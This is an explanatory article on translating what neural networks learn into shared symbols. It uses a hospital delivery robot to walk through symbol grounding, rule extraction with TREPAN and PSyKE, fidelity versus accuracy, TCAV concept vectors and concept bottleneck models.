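# Translating what neural networks learn into symbols that people and AI agents can share

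## What does it mean to translate learned knowledge into symbols, and why do it?

A trained neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights. In a network that recognises cats, training has adjusted a very large set of these weights until pictures of cats produce the right output. The network's file contains no sentences about whiskers or ears, so a person who opens it learns nothing about cats. Translating the network's knowledge into symbols means expressing it as words, rules or logical statements that people or other machines can use.

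*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2025), a literature review, defines extraction as distilling what a predictor has learned from data into symbolic form. In injection, its counterpart, designers write knowledge down and make the network conform to it. Extraction lets designers inspect a system whose workings they could not otherwise follow, and explain its output to others.

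### A robot that slows down

Suppose a hospital runs a delivery robot that carries medicines and linen between wards. Its makers trained it by trial and error. The robot tried movements, a program scored the results, and the training procedure adjusted the weights, or numbers, in a neural network to make high-scoring movements more likely. The trained network is the robot's policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. It takes in camera images and distance readings and outputs wheel speeds. After some weeks, the supervisor notices that the robot slows down in some corridors but not in others. Nobody programmed this, and she asks why. The hospital has also bought a second robot from another manufacturer, and it needs the same warning about those corridors. Copying the first robot's weights to the second would not work, because the second robot's network has a different layout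 and the same number would have a different effect there.

The knowledge behind the slowing down is sub-symbolic, meaning that it is stored in numbers that have no stated meaning individually. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes the variables in such systems as standing for fine-grained features below the level of the concepts that people consciously use. One weight in the robot might contribute a little to braking, turning at doors and avoiding wheelchairs, so no engineer could label it.

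A network's weights persist from one input to the next. An activation is the number one unit outputs for a given input, so it changes with every camera frame. The activations of a whole layer form a vector. In *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, Silver and Mitchell (2023) assume that both brains and artificial networks encode concepts in such vectors, and that experience has to shape the weights to produce the right vector. For example, Word2Vec, a network trained on text, represents "airplane" by 300 numbers.

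Silver and Mitchell define a concept as an object, a collection of objects or an abstract idea that an agent can learn and represent. In practice, it is a reusable unit of knowledge that sorts cases and helps with a task. If a pattern in the robot's activations separates the corridors where the robot brakes from the others, and the braking depends on that pattern, the robot has a concept, even if no one has a word for it. A symbol is a discrete, repeatable sign that refers to a concept, such as the word "peach" or a sports mascot. Grounding is the link between a symbol and the data or internal states it applies to. For "peach", it is whatever lets a person pick the peach out of a bowl of apples. For the robot's "slippery", it would be a procedure that decides from a camera frame whether the word fits.

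Brain recordings show that symbols and concepts are distinct. In the studies that Silver and Mitchell review, the English word "house" and the Portuguese "casa" evoke nearly the same brain activity. The length of a written word, a property of the symbol, can be decoded from the recordings 100 to 150 milliseconds after the word appears, but this signal has faded by 300 milliseconds. Whether the word names a graspable object, a property of the concept, can be decoded after about 200 milliseconds and remains decodable past 500. A classifier trained on some people's scans can also identify which word a new person is reading. Two people who exchange a word therefore already have much in common in how they represent it, while two robots with different networks and sensors, trained separately, may not.

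For the hospital, translation has three steps: finding, naming and sharing. Finding means locating a pattern in the robot's activations that functions as a concept. Naming means attaching a sign to it. Sharing means getting the supervisor and the second robot to apply that sign to the same corridors. An engineer may find a real pattern but name it badly. For example, she calls it "slippery" because the ten corridors she checked had just been mopped, but the pattern responds to glare on polished floors. Or she may name it well, but sharing fails because the second robot applies "slippery" only to standing water. People have the same trouble with their own words. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) points out that "tree" means different things to a forester, a genealogist and a computer scientist. Robotics researchers distinguish physical symbol grounding,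 which links symbols to the world, from social symbol grounding, which establishes shared symbols among agents. *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (2018), a survey, argues that a model of how symbols arise has to cover both.

### Why use symbols at all

Without symbols, an engineer could still give the supervisor an answer of sorts by handing her the activation vectors, or by playing her two hundred clips of the robot braking and two hundred of it driving on. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) treat these as the only alternatives to communicating in symbols. They consider the first, in which people learn to read the machine's internal representations, a poor way for humanity to design its own future. In the second, both sides use raw data such as images, videos and motion trajectories. Machine-learning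 researchers do this when they highlight the regions of an image that mattered to a decision. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that raw data will not work for tasks that involve long sequences of decisions and knowledge that could simply be stated, because it puts an "intolerably high cognitive load" on people.

The same holds for advice that people give the robot. Suppose the supervisor wants it to stay away from the maternity ward at night. She can say so in one sentence. If she could only mark the better of two recorded trajectories, she would have to judge pair after pair until the training procedure had inferred both the place and the hour from her choices. Kambhampati and colleagues grant that comparisons remain useful for skills that people cannot put into words, and they want symbols in addition to other channels. They ran no experiment on cognitive load, so their claim about it rests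 on its plausibility and on the observation that people coin terms even for mostly physical skills such as basketball. The claim is hard to dispute for the maternity ward, but less obvious when the supervisor asks "why?", because a single frame with the puddle highlighted might answer her better than a sentence.

The argument from communication does not depend on how the robot computes. Kambhampati and colleagues leave open whether a machine needs symbols for its own reasoning. They propose a symbolic interface alongside whatever system makes the decisions, built from symbols that already mean something to the people involved. Silver and Mitchell also regard symbols as communication tools first, and they deny that symbols are the building blocks of thought. But they hold that an agent also uses symbols to describe and steer its own neural activity and to narrow down what it learns next. One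 can accept the argument from communication without accepting this further claim.

Symbols also have practical advantages over weights. In *From Subsymbolic to Symbolic*, Pober, Luck and Rodrigues (2022) note that people can pass symbolic models on, translate them between languages, revise them, compose them and reuse them in another domain. The rule "Slow down where the floor is slippery" would fit any robot that can detect a slippery floor and control its speed.

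Omicini (2020), in *Not just for humans*, reaches a similar position from psychology. He contrasts intuitive cognition, which is fast, unconscious and pattern-based, with analytical cognition, which is slow, deliberate and limited by working memory. These roughly match sub-symbolic and symbolic AI, respectively. Intuition may well have the wider scope, but people can't pass it on directly. To share an intuition, they construct a rational account of it, and language, writing and books exist to carry such accounts. Omicini therefore holds that intelligence can exist without representation but can't be shared systematically without it.

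This leads Omicini to define explanation narrowly, as something the explainer does. He borrows the definition from the theory of mathematics teaching, which holds that nobody can handle a mathematical object directly. Learners only meet representations of it, each in a "semiotic register", a system of signs such as ordinary language, drawing or algebra. To explain is to transform the representation. Omicini calls it "conversion" when the register changes, as when a teacher goes from the equation of a curve to its drawing. He calls it "treatment" when the register stays the same, as when a teacher uses algebra to rewrite the curve from polar into Cartesian coordinates. The definition doesn't require the listener to understand, so an engineer who replaces an activation vector with "the floor looks slippery" has explained something even if the supervisor learns nothing from it.

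The analogy with mathematics is weakest on whether the two representations match, which is what matters most for the robot. A polar and a Cartesian equation of the same curve can be proved equivalent, but no proof connects an activation vector with the word "slippery", and Omicini offers no test of whether the new representation matches the old one. He even says that people sometimes make up their explanations. Silver and Mitchell cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for a similar point, that the reasons people give for an action are often not what caused it.

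Omicini also makes a more unusual claim, that software agents need explanations from one another. He imagines a legal decision-support system in which some agents are deep networks trained on different databases, while others reason logically over a formal encoding of the law. Existing agent communication languages let them exchange messages by giving them a shared syntax and a shared ontology (a formal list of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them). But to work out a joint, well-motivated proposal for the human decision makers, each agent would need some access to how the others reached their conclusions. Omicini therefore proposes giving every agent its own explanation module, though he describes no working system. The hospital robots are a simpler example. The second robot needs only the instruction "slow down in corridor B" today. If it also receives the reason, "the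 floor there is wet", it can slow down in corridor D tomorrow if that floor is wet, and drive at normal speed in B once the floor has dried.

### The symbol grounding problem

A message about wet floors helps the second robot only if "wet" connects to something in that robot's own sensor data. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) gave the general difficulty its name. It uses "symbol system" in a strict sense, to mean a set of arbitrary tokens, such as a logic program, that explicit rules combine and recombine based only on the tokens' shape. The rules are themselves strings of tokens, and an observer can assign a consistent meaning to the whole system. Harnad objected that this meaning comes from the observer.

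Harnad illustrated the problem first with the Chinese Room of the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself answering Chinese messages by following rules about the shapes of the characters. His answers would look perfect to a Chinese reader, but he would understand none of them. Harnad's own illustration is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who tries to learn the language from it goes from one meaningless string to the next and never reaches a meaning. A codebreaker might manage by drawing on a first language and experience of the world, but a learner with no first language could not, and Harnad adds that even the whole of Chinese literature would not help. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) restates the question as how a system's representations could be meaningful in themselves, independently of outside interpreters. It also notes that Harnad, unlike Searle,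 aimed only at symbolic AI and thought the problem solvable.

His solution builds symbols from the bottom up. The lowest level consists of iconic representations, which are analog copies of sensory input. An agent can use them to judge how alike two horses look, but they blend into one another, so it cannot use them to decide what counts as a horse. For that it needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from everything that might pass for one. A name attached to a categorical representation is an elementary symbol. The agent can then form new symbols by combining existing ones alone. If "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded in categorical representations, the agent can define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes", and could recognise a zebra the first time it sees one.

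Harnad proposed using neural networks to learn the detectors. On their own, he argued, they produce only an "inert taxonomy" of names that do not combine into statements. The symbols in a pure symbol system combine freely but refer to nothing.

The delivery robot has the opposite problem. Its activations already depend on its camera and distance sensors, but it lacks a word for what they detect. This removes half of Harnad's difficulty, but the word people choose may not fit the detector that training has produced.

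Researchers disagree about whether symbols must be grounded in the senses. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) maintains that meanings may well rest on other symbols, while *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) restates Harnad's view that written words are as ungrounded as any other symbol. The roboticist Luc Steels declared the grounding problem solved. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) reports his distinction between c-symbols, the tokens of computer science, and m-symbols, the meaning-bearing signs of the humanities and social sciences. A variable in the robot's software is a c-symbol, whatever its name, and a nurse's "slippery" is an m-symbol. Much of this dispute can be set aside for the hospital robots. Harnad restricted the problem to models of the mind and saw no reason to require grounding where ungrounded symbols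 do all that a machine's users want. But he expected grounding to improve performance in robotics and machine vision, and that applies to a warning about wet floors because the second robot has to find the floor.

The first robot may also have no detector for anything people have a word for. It might brake in response to a combination of glare, corridor width and distance from the last turn that predicts trouble well but that nobody has ever needed to mention. Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect a learning system's own abstractions to line up with human ones. They compare such a system to Wittgenstein's lion, which we could not understand even if it could talk. They would therefore start with the users' vocabulary and fit it to the machine, and they warn that symbols learned from the machine's own perspective may make no sense to people.

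Some findings in Silver and Mitchell's review suggest otherwise. Words with similar vectors in Word2Vec also tend to evoke similar brain activity. One model predicted brain activity for a noun using only how often the noun occurs near 25 verbs such as "eat" and "run". Given two new nouns and two new brain images, it matched them correctly 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But these representations come from human writing, which already uses human categories. A robot trained on camera frames and scores isn't given those categories, so the lion is a more serious worry for agents that learned by trial and error than for those that learned from text.

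### What a good translation must achieve

A translated symbol first needs grounding, a reasonably dependable way to decide from data whether it applies. Kambhampati and colleagues expect every learned grounding to be noisy, so a classifier will sometimes label a dry floor as wet. Whatever uses the symbol must tolerate such errors or check with a person.

Faithfulness is harder to establish. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the behaviour. Harnad gives the example of a thermostat, which behaves in accordance with the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees" but doesn't follow it, because no such rule exists inside the thermostat. Almost no sentence about a trained network is written in its weights either, so we can't require that of an explanation, but we can require that the behaviour depend on the factor the explanation names. "The robot slows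 down on wet floors" may match every case on record while the network is reacting to the yellow signs that cleaners put out. The explanation would then wrongly predict that the robot slows down on a wet floor with no sign.

A symbol is in common use when the parties apply it to nearly the same cases in nearly the same way. *Mutual Understanding Between People and Systems via Neurosymbolic AI and Knowledge Graphs* (Celino, Scrocca and Chiatti, 2025) adopts a definition on which mutual understanding happens when different minds infer that they agree. It distinguishes this from conceptual alignment, in which their representations are compatible. The inference can be wrong. The supervisor and the two robots might agree about mopped floors for months, then disagree on the first morning with ice at the ambulance entrance. The paper also lists knowledge governance, the rules and roles that regulate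 how agents share and exchange knowledge. In the hospital, somebody has to decide who may change what counts as "slippery" once staff and machines rely on the term.

The last requirement is that the symbol combine with others. Pober and colleagues show why with the video game Pong, seen as a series of black-and-white images. Suppose that a paddle moves up between two frames. A program could give that whole change one indivisible symbol, but it could then say nothing about what the change consists of, and could not apply it to the ball. If instead the symbol for the paddle includes its position, "up" becomes a change in position and carries over to any object. They also state a check. Write a₀ for the paddle's patch of pixels in the earlier frame, a₁ for the patch in the later one, τ for the change between them, and σ for the translation into symbols. Then applying the translated change to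 the translated patch should give the translation of the later patch:

σ(τ)(σ(a₀)) = σ(a₁)

They accept a good-enough approximation to this, and their paper proposes a design without a working system. The robot's case is similar. A single label for "slippery corridor B" doesn't help in corridor D, but a separate label for "slippery" can be combined with "ramp" to warn about a place where neither robot has been.

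These requirements can conflict. Everyone in the hospital already uses the word "slippery", but it may misdescribe what makes the robot brake. A label such as "C17", defined as exactly the pattern that the engineer found, would identify the cause correctly, but the supervisor wouldn't know what it means.

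## How are rules extracted from a trained model?

Rule extraction needs no new labels such as "slippery" or "C17", because it uses the existing names of the network's inputs. Suppose a network's inputs are table columns for floor wetness, glare and corridor width. An extraction method combines these column names into if-then rules that give the same outputs as the network. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, a review by Giovanni Ciatto and colleagues, requires that the network has already been trained and that the rules can make predictions themselves, so that someone can compare their outputs with the network's. Rules that imitate a network like this are called a surrogate model. The procedure is more broadly called symbolic knowledge extraction, because the result can also be a decision tree or a table.

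### Working from weights or from outputs

Some methods, called decompositional, work from the network's internal parameters. A unit in a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs a number that depends on the total. For example, a unit might have three yes-or-no inputs, "wet floor", "glare" and "ramp", each with a weight of 1, and switch on when the total exceeds 1.5. An engineer can replace this unit with the rule "at least two of the three hold", do the same for the other units, and then combine the rules into one set that leads from the network's inputs to its output.

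This works only if the units behave like switches, and many units give graded outputs. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, point out that several earlier algorithms assumed switch-like units. Those algorithms also produced only rules of the form "if A and B and C", and in Craven and Shavlik's earlier experiments the rule sets were typically far too complex to understand.

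Pedagogical methods feed inputs to the network, record its outputs and fit rules to the pairs, without looking inside the network. Nearly half of the 132 extraction methods that Ciatto and colleagues catalogued work this way. In principle, a pedagogical method applies to any predictor, whereas a decompositional method works only on one type of model, such as a network with exactly three layers. The hospital could therefore use the same pedagogical method on both of its robots. Ciatto and colleagues expect decompositional methods to be more precise because they have more information to work with, but they don't present this as a measured result.

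### TREPAN, step by step

Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, is a pedagogical method that produces a decision tree. Suppose for now that the robot's network takes five named readings instead of camera images: floor wetness, glare, corridor width, distance from the last turn, and whether a yellow warning sign is present. It outputs "brake" or "drive on".

TREPAN first runs the network on all the training examples and replaces their original labels with the network's outputs. If the network brakes in a dry corridor where it should have driven on, that corridor is labeled "brake", because the tree has to imitate the network, including its mistakes.

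TREPAN can also make up new cases. It estimates from the training data how often each value of each feature occurs, using simple counts for yes-or-no features and a smoothed curve for continuous ones. It then picks random values for wetness, glare, width and the other features, and uses the network to label the invented corridor. An algorithm that learns a tree directly from data can't do this, so it has few examples to work with in the lower branches. TREPAN considers a minimum number of cases before every split, which Craven and Shavlik set at 1,000. The invented cases must satisfy all the conditions on the path to that split.

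The tree starts as a single leaf and grows where growth promises to help most. For each leaf n, TREPAN computes

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that end up at the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree and the network give the same output. A leaf that receives 40% of cases and matches the network on 95% of them scores 0.02. One that receives only 10% but matches on 60% scores 0.04, so TREPAN splits that leaf first.

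To split a leaf, TREPAN finds the single condition that best separates "brake" from "drive on", such as "wetness above 0.3". It then tries to expand this condition into an m-of-n test, which holds when at least m of the n listed conditions hold. Each step adds a condition to the list and either keeps m the same or raises it by one. M-of-n tests suit neural networks because a unit also adds up evidence from several inputs.

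TREPAN stops splitting a leaf once it is very likely that nearly all the cases reaching it get the same output from the network. In the experiments, the chance that the true share was below 95% had to be less than 5%. The user also sets a maximum tree size, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes, the points where the tree branches. Each path from the top of the finished tree to a leaf is one rule. For the robot, a rule might read: "If at least two of wet floor, strong glare and warning sign hold, and the corridor is narrower than two metres, brake."

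Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets and compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a decision tree directly from the data. All figures are percentages on test examples.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
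| Protein-coding regions in DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The trees extracted from the networks were more accurate on every task than the trees learned directly from the data, although the difference on the promoter task was not statistically significant. So, at least on tasks like these, training a network and extracting a tree from it can produce a more accurate readable model than learning a tree directly.

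### Fidelity, accuracy and readability

Accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match the truth, while fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the network it imitates. The two can differ, as with the promoter tree, which matched the truth more often than it matched its network.

The robot's case shows how far. Suppose its network makes the right choice between braking and driving on in 90 of 100 corridors, and the extracted rules agree with the network in 95. In the remaining five, the rules and the network give opposite outputs, and since there are only two options, exactly one of them is right. If the network was wrong in all five, the rules correct five mistakes and are right in 95 corridors. If the network was right in all five, the rules add five mistakes and are right in only 85. In general,

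accuracy of the rules = N − D + 2C

where N is the network's accuracy, D is the share of cases in which the rules and the network disagree, and C is the share in which they disagree and the network is wrong. Here N is 90 and D is 5, while C can be anything from 0 to 5. Anyone who wants to know how good the rules are has to test them against the truth as well.

The same equation applies to the promoter result, because whether a stretch of DNA is a promoter is also a two-way decision. The network's accuracy was 90.6%, the tree's was 87.6%, and they disagreed on 14.3% of the examples, so C is 5.65. The tree corrected the network on 5.65% of the examples and introduced new errors on 8.65%.

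A surrogate with high fidelity can also be useless. If the robot brakes in only five of 100 corridors, the single rule "never brake" has a fidelity of 95%, but it is wrong about the five corridors that the supervisor asked about. She would need a separate fidelity score for those five.

Readability is the hardest of the three to measure. Craven and Shavlik called the comprehensibility of a tree "problematic to measure" and counted internal nodes and symbols instead. For protein-coding regions, the C4.5 tree had 155 internal nodes on average, while TREPAN's had 10 and used 36 symbols. But TREPAN was limited to 15 nodes, so its tree's small size partly reflects that limit. Craven and Shavlik acknowledged that in some domains only a very large tree will reach high fidelity.

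### PSyKE and rules for other agents

Ciatto and colleagues found runnable code for only 27 of the 132 extraction methods, and only 10 of those came as reusable libraries. *On the Design of PSyKE* (Sabbatini, Ciatto and colleagues, 2021) addresses this shortage with a Python library that supports many extraction algorithms through one interface. PSyKE's methods are pedagogical and include TREPAN. The user supplies a trained model, its training data, and a schema listing the column names and types. PSyKE produces rules in Prolog, a logic programming language that both people and programs can read.

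In *Intelligent Agents from Symbolic to Neurosymbolic Systems*, Agiollo, Calegari and colleagues (2026) name two other public libraries, ruleex and Rule_Extraction_From_Trees. They also list fields where researchers have applied extraction, including credit-risk evaluation, intrusion detection in computer networks, space mission diagnostics and medicine. Many of these fields keep records with named columns, which the methods need.

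A person who reads the Prolog rule "brake if wetness exceeds 0.3" can guess what "wetness" means, but the second robot's software can't. *Semantic Web-based Interoperability for Intelligent Agents with PSyKE* (Sabbatini, Ciatto and Omicini, 2022) therefore extends the library so that it can also write its rules using terms defined in an ontology, with the existing standards OWL for the ontology and SWRL for the rules. PSyKE turns a table into an ontology by creating one class for the kind of thing the table describes, one property for each column, and one individual for each row.

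One demonstration uses a well-known data set of 150 iris flowers with four measurements each. The researchers trained a classifier that labels a flower based on the most similar flowers on record, then fitted a decision tree to the classifier's outputs. The tree gave three rules. If the petal is at most 2.75 cm long, the flower is a setosa. Otherwise, if the petal is wider than 1.68 cm, it is a virginica. Otherwise, it is a versicolor.

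Translating even these three rules into SWRL takes some care. Prolog tries rules in order, so the virginica rule doesn't need to repeat that the petal is longer than 2.75 cm. SWRL rules have no order, so each one must include all its conditions. A final "otherwise" rule is impossible because it would apply to every flower and contradict the other rules. SWRL also can't calculate an output from several inputs. A rule could set the robot's speed to 0.5 metres per second, but not to a value that rises with corridor width and falls with wetness.

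In return, the hospital could use existing reasoning programs to check the rules. These programs detect when two rules assign the same flower to different species, which can happen because some extraction algorithms produce overlapping rules. They also detect when a rule contradicts a flower's recorded species, for example because the classifier mislabelled that flower. Sabbatini and colleagues want to use these contradictions for debugging, but they had not yet tried the method on complex real-world data or with end users.

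The second robot could load the first robot's rules, but the properties in the ontology still take their names from the first robot's columns. If the second robot's "wetness" column records air humidity, the rule will run without an error but make the robot brake in the wrong places. The extension works only if the agents already agree on what the terms mean, and reaching that agreement is a separate problem.

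### Trained policies and large language models

The robot's network is a policy learned by trial and error. Ciatto and colleagues knew of no extraction method designed for such networks, but they thought existing methods could be applied to them. In *Deep-Learning-based Fuzzy Symbolic Processing with Agents Capable of Knowledge Communication*, Honda and Hagiwara (2022) tried something close to this on two simulated control tasks. In one, MountainCar, an agent has to get a car to the top of a hill by accelerating left, accelerating right or doing neither. It observes only the car's position and velocity.

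Honda and Hagiwara trained two agents with different algorithms and recorded their behavior. They replaced the recorded numbers with words, such as "very left" or "a little left" for a position. They set the boundaries between words by dividing the positions each agent had visited into groups. A second network learned to produce the action from the words. With one word for each side ("left" and "right") and one for each direction of movement, this network chose the same action as the original agent in 86% of test cases for one agent and 94% for the other. With five words for each side and direction, the figures rose to 98% and 97%.

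Honda and Hagiwara's copy is itself a neural network, so nobody can read it directly. In MountainCar, the coarsest copy uses two words for each of two variables. That makes four situations, so an engineer could print the copy as four rules, leaving aside the trial number that accompanies each case. Ten words per variable make 100 situations, which still fit on a page or two. The second task, balancing a pole on a cart, has four variables, so ten words for each would make a table of 10,000 situations, which few people would read.

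Extracting rules from large language models is harder still, because text has no fixed set of columns and the output may also be text. Agiollo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper, *From large language models to small logic programs*, whose subtitle describes building global explanations from "disagreeing local post-hoc explainers". A local explainer accounts for a single output, for instance by scoring how much each input word mattered. If two explainers conflict on the same output, they can't both be right, and rules built from either may repeat the error. Checking the finished rules for fidelity would show whether they match the model's outputs, but not which explainer had identified the words that mattered.

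### The right output for the wrong reason

That problem affects every surrogate model. If wet floors and the cleaners' yellow signs always occur together in the hospital's records, "brake if the floor is wet" and "brake if there is a sign" have the same fidelity. The tree algorithm may pick either rule, regardless of whether the network reacts to the wet floor or the sign.

TREPAN helps here because it invents cases by drawing each feature separately. Some of the invented corridors will have a wet floor and no sign, and the network's outputs for those show which feature matters. But drawing features separately also produces impossible cases, such as a flooded floor that reflects no light, and the tree may use up some of its limited splits on imitating the network in those cases. The method also doesn't help if the table has no column for signs.

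Advocates of extraction sometimes claim more than fidelity can support, since high fidelity shows only that the extracted rules usually give the same outputs as the network. Sabbatini and colleagues write that the extracted knowledge aims at revealing the "inner working" of the black box. Ciatto and colleagues suggest that users could find cases in which a predictor gets the right answer by an unethical process. But if a lending network relied partly on postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, a tree that mentions only income and debt might still match it on 95% of applications, and an auditor who read the tree would clear the network.

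One reasonable reply is that, for some purposes, only behaviour matters. Ciatto and colleagues' definition requires only that the rules reflect the predictor's behaviour, and a supervisor who wants to know where the robot will brake can use rules that predict this well, whatever happens inside the network. A second reply is to discard the network and use the rules in its place. The rules are then the reason for every decision, so the question of faithfulness no longer arises. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, this would have lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.0 percentage points, which may be acceptable for a loan decision that someone has to justify.

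The third reply is to use the rules for repair. Ciatto and colleagues propose a loop in which engineers train a network, extract its rules, correct the ones that look wrong, and inject the corrected rules back into the network. One way to inject them is to penalise the network during training whenever it violates them. If the extracted rules have the robot braking only where there is a sign, an engineer could add "brake on any wet floor". This can improve the robot even if the extracted rules were wrong about why it brakes. The loop is a proposal, and the engineer would still have to test the retrained robot on wet floors without signs.

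### Long rule sets and unnamed pixels

Extracted rule sets tend to grow with the task. An m-of-n test can shorten them considerably. For example, "at least five of these ten conditions" replaces 252 separate combinations of five. Later researchers have also worked on smaller trees, and *Single Tree Approximation*, an overview of such methods, describes an extension of TREPAN that uses four ways of splitting to keep the tree compact. These methods don't guarantee a description that is both short and faithful, because the network may have learned something that can't be described that way. In that case, the user has to choose between a tree that is too long to read and one that leaves out part of the network's behaviour.

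A more expressive logic might help. According to Ciatto and colleagues, nearly everything that current methods extract is propositional logic, in which each condition is a fixed statement that is true or false. PSyKE's rules contain variables, but in the iris example the variable only stands for the flower, and each condition compares one measurement with a constant. First-order logic can also express relations between things, so it can state "slow down in any corridor that adjoins a wet one" as a single rule, while propositional logic requires a separate rule for every pair of adjoining corridors.

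Neither remedy helps with the robot's real input, which is a camera image. A 640 by 480 pixel image has at least 307,200 columns, identified only by position. A rule such as "if pixel 212,340 is brighter than 0.8 and pixel 212,341 is brighter than 0.7, brake" might imitate the network closely, but the supervisor would learn nothing from it. The vast majority of methods in the review work on tables of numbers or categories, and the few that handle images date from 2020 or later.

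An engineer could label recorded images by hand with "wet", "sign" and "glare" and grow a tree over those labels, but she would lose much of the benefit of queries. TREPAN can generate a row that contains "wet" and "no sign", but the network takes images as input, so she would have to find such a corridor, stage one or generate a realistic picture of it. She would also have to guess in advance which labels matter. To avoid guessing, she would have to look for the conditions in the network's activations.

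## How are concepts found and named inside a neural network?

An engineer can record one layer's activation vector for every camera frame, then choose a word and look for a matching pattern in the vectors. She can also rebuild the network so that it has to compute its output from words she has chosen. Or she can use a second network to break the vectors into parts, and name the parts afterwards.

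### Starting from a word

Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the network uses the concept "wet floor". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The engineer collects photos of wet floors and a second set of random photos, runs both through the network and records the activation vectors at one layer. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of vectors with a flat boundary. The concept vector v is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the wet-floor side. This process doesn't change the network, and the network's training data doesn't need to have included the label "wet floor".

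If the classifier works, the activations contain information about wet floors. The network may still ignore that information when it brakes, so Kim and colleagues also measure how the output responds to the concept. Write a for the activation vector of a frame x, and F(a) for the braking score that the remaining layers compute from it. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is

S(x) = ∇F(a) · v

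The gradient ∇F(a) lists how fast the score rises with each activation, so S(x) is how fast the score rises as the activations a move in the direction of v. If the layer had only two units, with a gradient of (0.5, −0.1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), S(x) would be 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22, so moving the activations slightly toward "wet floor" would slightly raise the braking score. The TCAV score is the share of all braking frames for which S(x) is positive. It uses only the sign of S(x), so a score of 0.9 could come from effects too small to matter.

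Training a classifier to separate any two sets of photos produces a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random photos, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In a network that classifies ordinary photographs, this test discarded vectors for "dotted" that had scored highly for zebras. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" consistently ranked as most important.

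A better check needs a network whose reliance on a concept is known. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each picture, and made the captions wrong at different rates. They removed the captions to see which networks still recognised the objects. Every network had relied mainly on the image for cabs, but some had relied on the caption for cucumbers, and the TCAV scores closely matched this difference. Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced an output. They correctly judged whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This weakens the idea that the hospital supervisor could simply look at a frame with the puddle highlighted, although the experiment didn't test whether people would do better with TCAV scores.

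TCAV also helped diagnose errors in a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. It gave a high score at level 1 to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe level, and the network often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight, but TCAV provides no way to do this.

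Its main weakness is that it depends on the choice of examples. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the people in the "CEO" photos wore suits. If every wet floor in the engineer's photos has a yellow sign on it, her vector will partly stand for signs. She can reduce this by training the classifier to distinguish wet floors without signs from dry floors with them. But she has to suspect the signs first, and she can only find concepts she thinks to look for.

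### Building the words in

The engineer could instead design the network so that every decision passes through named concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks of the form

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

where g turns the input x into a score for each concept and f computes the answer from those scores alone. In one example the concepts include "bone spurs" and the answer is the severity of arthritis. For the robot, g might output 0.9 for "wet floor", 0.1 for "sign" and 0.7 for "glare", and f would decide from these three numbers whether to brake. If the floor is in fact dry, the supervisor can change 0.9 to 0 and see what the robot would do.

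Designers can train g first and f afterwards, or train both together on the sum of the answer error and the concept error, with a weight λ that sets their balance. On the tasks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, these networks made about as many errors as ordinary ones. However, *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) notes that every training example needs labels for the concepts as well as for the answer. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), newer versions avoid the need for concept labels by using models that match images to text, mostly CLIP. The meaning of "wet floor" then depends on what CLIP associates with those words, which may differ from what the nurses mean.

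A concept score can also carry information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call leakage. Suppose g outputs 0.95 for a wet floor with a sign and 0.85 for a wet floor without one. Both scores mean "wet", so the concept accuracy is perfect. But f can tell the two cases apart, and training reinforces this if signs help predict the right action. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that raises its score for the class "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

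*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines the kind of leakage that concerns the answer as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The predicted concept Ĉ leaks if it provides more information about the answer Y than the true concept C does. Leakage also makes the supervisor's corrections less reliable. If she overwrites the score for "wet floor", she also erases the hidden information about the sign, so she can no longer tell from the robot's reaction what effect wetness has on its own.

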